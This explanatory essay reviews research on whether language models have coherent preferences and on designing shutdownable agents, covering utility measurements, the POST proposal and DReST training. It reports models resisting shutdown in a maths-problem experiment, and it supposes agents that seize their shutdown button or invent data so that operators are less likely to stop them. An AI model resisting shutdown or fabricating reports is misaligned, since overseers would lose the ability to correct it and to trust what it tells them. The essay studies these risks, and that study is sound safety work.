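In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. In each question, they described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on pairs that seemed close and outcomes that had rarely come up.

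Models don't always give the same answer twice. To allow for this, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If a kayak has an average of 1, a horse has an average of 0, and σ² is 1/2 for both, the language model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

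They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Property | Measure | Result in the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively and consistently the model picks one outcome over another | More decisive than weaker models |
| Transitivity | Chance that the choices among three outcomes form a cycle | Below 1% in the largest |
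| Fit to a utility function | How often the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting | More often than in weaker models |
| Expected utility | Difference between the utility of a lottery and the average utility of its prizes | Smaller than in weaker models |
| Acting on utilities | How often the answer to an open question is the option with the highest utility | Over 60% in the largest |

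One open-ended question was which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it read a description of that outcome, and these estimates were more accurate for larger models.

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so a rate below 1% is low. But many sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. Someone who prefers a kayak to $10, and $10 to an asteroid impact, will probably avoid a cycle among those three, even if her preferences among other outcomes are confused.

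### Indifference or a gap?

Completeness is harder to measure than transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues treated growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and is never decisive. An agent with many gaps in its preferences may seem decisive if it follows a fixed rule when forced to choose. A question with only two permitted answers makes every pair of outcomes look comparable, as does equating preferences with choices.

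The models' answers also sometimes depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern when it had no clear preference, but favoured "B".

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference by always answering "A", whichever order the two outcomes are listed in. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split, which made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate for a wide range of models. So a model that answers this way probably does favour neither outcome. But it could equally have a preferential gap instead of being indifferent, because $10,000 is a very large sweetening of $3,000, and a large enough sweetening can produce a preference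 despite a gap. For example, a woman with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album might choose the egg if it came with ten million dollars.

The sweetening test needs a smaller change. We could first check that GPT-4o reliably chooses $3,100 over $3,000, then offer it $3,100 or the car. If it is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the $3,100. If it still answers "A" in both orders, either it has a preferential gap or its preferences aren't transitive.

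No Thurstonian model can represent a gap like this, however much the utilities vary. If the car and $3,000 each win half the time, they must have the same average utility. If the car and $3,100 also each win half the time, all three averages are the same, and $3,100 would have to beat $3,000 only half the time. Gaps would therefore reduce the accuracy of the fit, but only if the questions included comparisons like these three.

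A random sample of outcomes contains few sets of three that include both an ordinary and a slightly better version of the same thing. Even if the 500 outcomes consisted of 250 such pairs, only about 0.6% of all sets of three would include both versions of anything. The published examples, which include a kayak, a horse and a cloud storage account, are mostly not improved versions of one another. The good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that the models have no gaps in their preferences.

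### Does the context change the answers?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and a smaller version of it ranked outcomes the same way when irrelevant features of the question changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and put the questions in the middle of software engineering tasks. The utilities were strongly correlated in each case.

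Two rankings can be strongly correlated across very different outcomes even when they disagree about many pairs of similar ones. If we rank 500 outcomes and then swap first with second, third with fourth and so on, 250 preferences reverse, but the correlation between the two rankings is still above 0.9999. A dealer trying to build a money pump would look for these close pairs.

The software tasks are also a limited test of path-independence, because they are unrelated to the kayak or the horse. The woman with the inherited watch would probably give the same answers after reading some computer code. A better test would tell the model that it already has the kayak and offer it the horse, then swap the two.

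Some changes of context have large effects. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician before asking for its preferences. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The model may have been playing a part without any change in its own preferences, but the helpful assistant that answers when nobody assigns a part may also be a part that it learned in training.

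Wording also affects how models act on their instructions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%.

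Thorstad reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. The models may have had the goal of doing what the user wanted all along, and the clearer instructions may have changed only their beliefs about what that was. The resistance rates would be the same if the instructions had changed their goals.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for removing one source of ambiguity in shutdown requests, that the agent may not know who sent them. The method inserts a request into a recorded run of an AI agent and lets the agent check a signature to see whether the request is genuine. Because the recordings can come from real tasks, researchers can also use the method to compare an agent's behaviour across different histories.

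### Do the preferences stay the same?

There is less evidence that models have static preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of up to five years. They found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the way GPT-4o discounted delayed money much better than an exponential curve did. The hyperbolic curve also fitted better for more capable models, though they excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

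Only some agents that discount hyperbolically change their minds as the payment dates approach. The experiment can't show whether the model would, because every question offered an immediate payment and nobody asked the model again when a later payment was due.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. The more capable the model, the more it tended to dislike the larger reversals. Omohundro's argument about protecting one's goals would predict this, but the models were only rating descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

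Changing a model's preferences from outside seems fairly easy. In the same study, training a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The assembly's members were played by a larger Llama model, which was given profiles of Americans drawn from census data. A model's preferences may therefore last only until its developer trains it again.

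### Why an agent might care about its off switch

If training can change preferences this much, a designer may be able to create gaps in them deliberately. Thornley wants to do this to solve the shutdown problem. Thorstad describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

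In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can reduce this to 10% or increase it to 90%. If carrying on has a utility of 10 and shutting down a utility of 4, then the expected utilities are:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility |
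|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Make a press less likely | 10% | 9.4 |
| Make a press more likely | 90% | 4.6 |

If shutting down had the higher utility, the agent would try to get the button pressed. Thornley proved, under several assumptions, that an agent that prefers one result to the other will try to influence whether the button is pressed.

An agent with complete preferences has an incentive to interfere with its shutdown unless it is exactly indifferent between carrying on and shutting down. That indifference is hard to maintain in an agent that cares about anything else. If it collects coins and is indifferent between shutting down now and carrying on to collect five more, it will prefer to carry on if it can collect six. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a preferential gap between the two options, which means it has no preference between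 them and may still have none when a coin is added to one. It can therefore want coins and still have no preference about when it shuts down.

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button and not about the interference itself. Thorstad thinks this ignores how a request to stop can affect what the agent chooses. His dog would like to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An AI agent might likewise want to carry on, but want even more to respect a request to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which might change the agent's mind even if it cares only about results.

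A utility function can be about an agent's conduct as well as the state of the world. A trading program could get a utility of 1 for making the most profitable trade, or for making no trade if that one would be illegal, and 0 for anything else. This program has complete preferences but no reason to break the law. A designer could try to give an agent a similar aversion to touching its off switch. Thornley replies that this aversion would be difficult to train reliably. So gaps in an agent's preferences are not the only possible solution, and the case for them depends partly on which preferences are easiest to train.

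### Rewarding an agent for varying its lifespan

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of the agent's actions and the situations they lead to, and its length is how long the agent runs before it shuts down.

For example, the agent prefers two coins in five steps to one coin in five steps. But it has no preference between one coin in two steps and two coins in five steps. Adding a third coin to the longer run doesn't create a preference, just as adding a dollar doesn't create one between the egg and the album.

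In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to produce this pattern with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It gives an agent less reward for choosing a trajectory length it has already chosen in the same series of runs.

A simplified series of two runs shows why this encourages random choice. Suppose the reward for a run is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. If the second run is the same length as the first, we multiply its reward by 0.9. An agent that collects every available coin gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it always chooses the same length, whether short or long. If it instead chooses short or long with equal probability on each run, it avoids the discount half the time, so its expected total is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95.

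An agent that alternated between short and long would get a reward of 2, so the designers make sure it can't tell which run it is in. The reward also has to be the share of available coins that the agent collects. If the agent got one unit of reward for each coin, a long run with ten coins would still bring more reward than a short run with one, even after the discount. Because collecting fewer coins always reduces the reward, the agent has a reason to do well at whichever length it chooses.

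They tested DReST in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves from square to square. The agent collects coins by reaching them, and can delay its shutdown by stepping on a button. They measured neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σₗ P(l)·log₂P(l)

P(l) is the probability that the run has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The other measure was usefulness:

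Usefulness = Σₗ P(l)·C(l)/M(l)

C(l) is the expected number of coins the agent collects in a run of length l, and M(l) is the highest expected number any policy could achieve. If the agent chooses short and long runs equally often, and collects the maximum in short runs and half the maximum in long runs, its usefulness is 0.75.

The agents learned to score well on both measures. But random choice in a single gridworld doesn't show that an agent has a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent might also choose at random. The sweetening test requires moving the agent to another grid where one of the runs offers more coins. An agent that was indifferent in the first grid should now prefer the improved run.

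A utility function can still fit an agent that remains neutral. It scores each run by the coins collected as a share of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run always tie. But the utility of collecting two coins in five steps then depends on how many coins were available. This again makes the preferences complete by adding to the description of the outcome. Doing so is harmless if we remember that the agent's behaviour towards its off switch is unchanged.

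### From random choices to real decisions

A designer doesn't want an agent that chooses at random whether to delay its own shutdown. Thornley replies that advanced agents will rarely know how long they will run, so they will be choosing between lotteries. He expects agents that satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) not to use resources to make one run length more likely than another.

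*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proves that Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) and some further conditions imply a principle called Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Roughly, it acts as if it could not affect when it will shut down.

In the following example, the agent loses one unit of utility in the first step if it blocks the button. If it is still running in the second step, it gains two units.

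| Action | Utility if shut down after one step | Utility if shut down after two steps | Chance of lasting two steps | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser blocks the button because doing so makes a longer run more likely. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the two actions separately for each length, and it leaves the button alone because that is better by one unit at both lengths.

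The argument from the gridworlds to this example depends on an empirical guess. People who choose arbitrarily between two things are usually unwilling to pay for one rather than the other, and Thornley hopes that training an agent to choose arbitrarily will also make it unwilling to pay. This is not guaranteed, because an AI system could learn to vary its choices and still pay to stay running longer when given the option.

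In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied DReST to larger systems. They trained neural networks to navigate gridworlds and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained systems remained neutral and useful in situations absent from their training.

According to Thorstad, the gridworld agents came close to the highest possible scores for both usefulness and neutrality.

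A more direct test of Thornley's guess is to see whether a model will give something up to influence when it shuts down, because refusing to do so is much closer to what a designer wants than choosing at random. But even if small models refused, a more capable one might find ways nobody anticipated to influence its shutdown without giving anything up.

### What neutrality costs

Usefulness, as defined here, leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by the word. Thorstad considers a gridworld in which an agent can extend a run from two steps to five. If one coin is within reach in two steps and two are within reach in five, the results are as follows:

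| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long run | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chooses each length half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both agents are maximally useful, but the neutral one collects fewer coins. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. He compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The argument ignores how not paying affects his chances of going to jail.

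As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary notion of usefulness. Some of the loss is also unavoidable if the agent is to leave its off switch alone. An agent that would do a lot to reach the 100 coins has a strong reason to block a button that would stop it from reaching them. An operator who wants the coins can let the agent run for longer.

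The tax could be a bigger problem when an agent has to look after itself. Suppose a warehouse robot's battery is running low, and a flat battery counts as a shutdown. Driving to the charger takes time away from moving boxes, and the only benefit is a longer run, which a neutral robot ignores. Its designers would have to treat only operator-requested stops as shutdowns, or give the robot a separate reason to charge.

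### The preferences that behaviour reveals

Wentworth objected that a designer's control over an agent's internal preferences isn't enough, because an observer would also infer preferences from the agent's behaviour, assuming that it spends resources to get what it prefers. A shutdownable agent has to refuse to spend resources on having its shutdown button pressed or on keeping it unpressed, while still spending them on better results in either case. An observer would infer that the agent has a gap in its preferences between the two cases.

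Whether the agent decides by Thornley's Caprice Rule or some other rule, the gap in its behaviour has to last. Wentworth worried that trammelling would close it. We can think of the agent as a committee of two, one member caring about what happens if the button is pressed and the other about what happens if it isn't. They might agree to block the button when a longer run would be especially valuable, and to press it when a shorter run would be.

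Thornley replied that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse an existing preference. In the example with the blocked button, the agent already prefers to leave the button alone, because it does better that way whenever it shuts down. He argued that trammelling could interfere only if the agent first chose between some of the possible results as if the others were impossible, and later discovered that they were possible. He expects competent agents not to assign zero probability to things that might happen.

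This reply works as long as resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off, however long it runs. One reader gave several examples where it might not. An agent may have spare computing time it can use to take control of the button. It may be working on a plan that will produce results only in the distant future, so diverting some effort from the plan loses nothing if the agent is shut down tomorrow. It may also find that inventing data for its operators takes less effort than collecting it, and that the invented data makes them less likely to shut it down.

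In the case of the spare computing time, the agent's preferences allow it to take control of the button but don't require it to. Similarly, the woman's preferences allowed her either to keep her egg or to pay to end up with it again, but she could protect herself by remembering what she had turned down. The agent loses nothing by its own standards if it takes control, so a rule against dominated strategies won't help its operators.

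A shutdown button that needs maintenance is a harder case. Repairing it takes effort that the agent could spend on its task, and affects only when the agent will shut down. The preferences that stop the agent from spending effort to block the button will also stop it from spending effort to repair a broken one.
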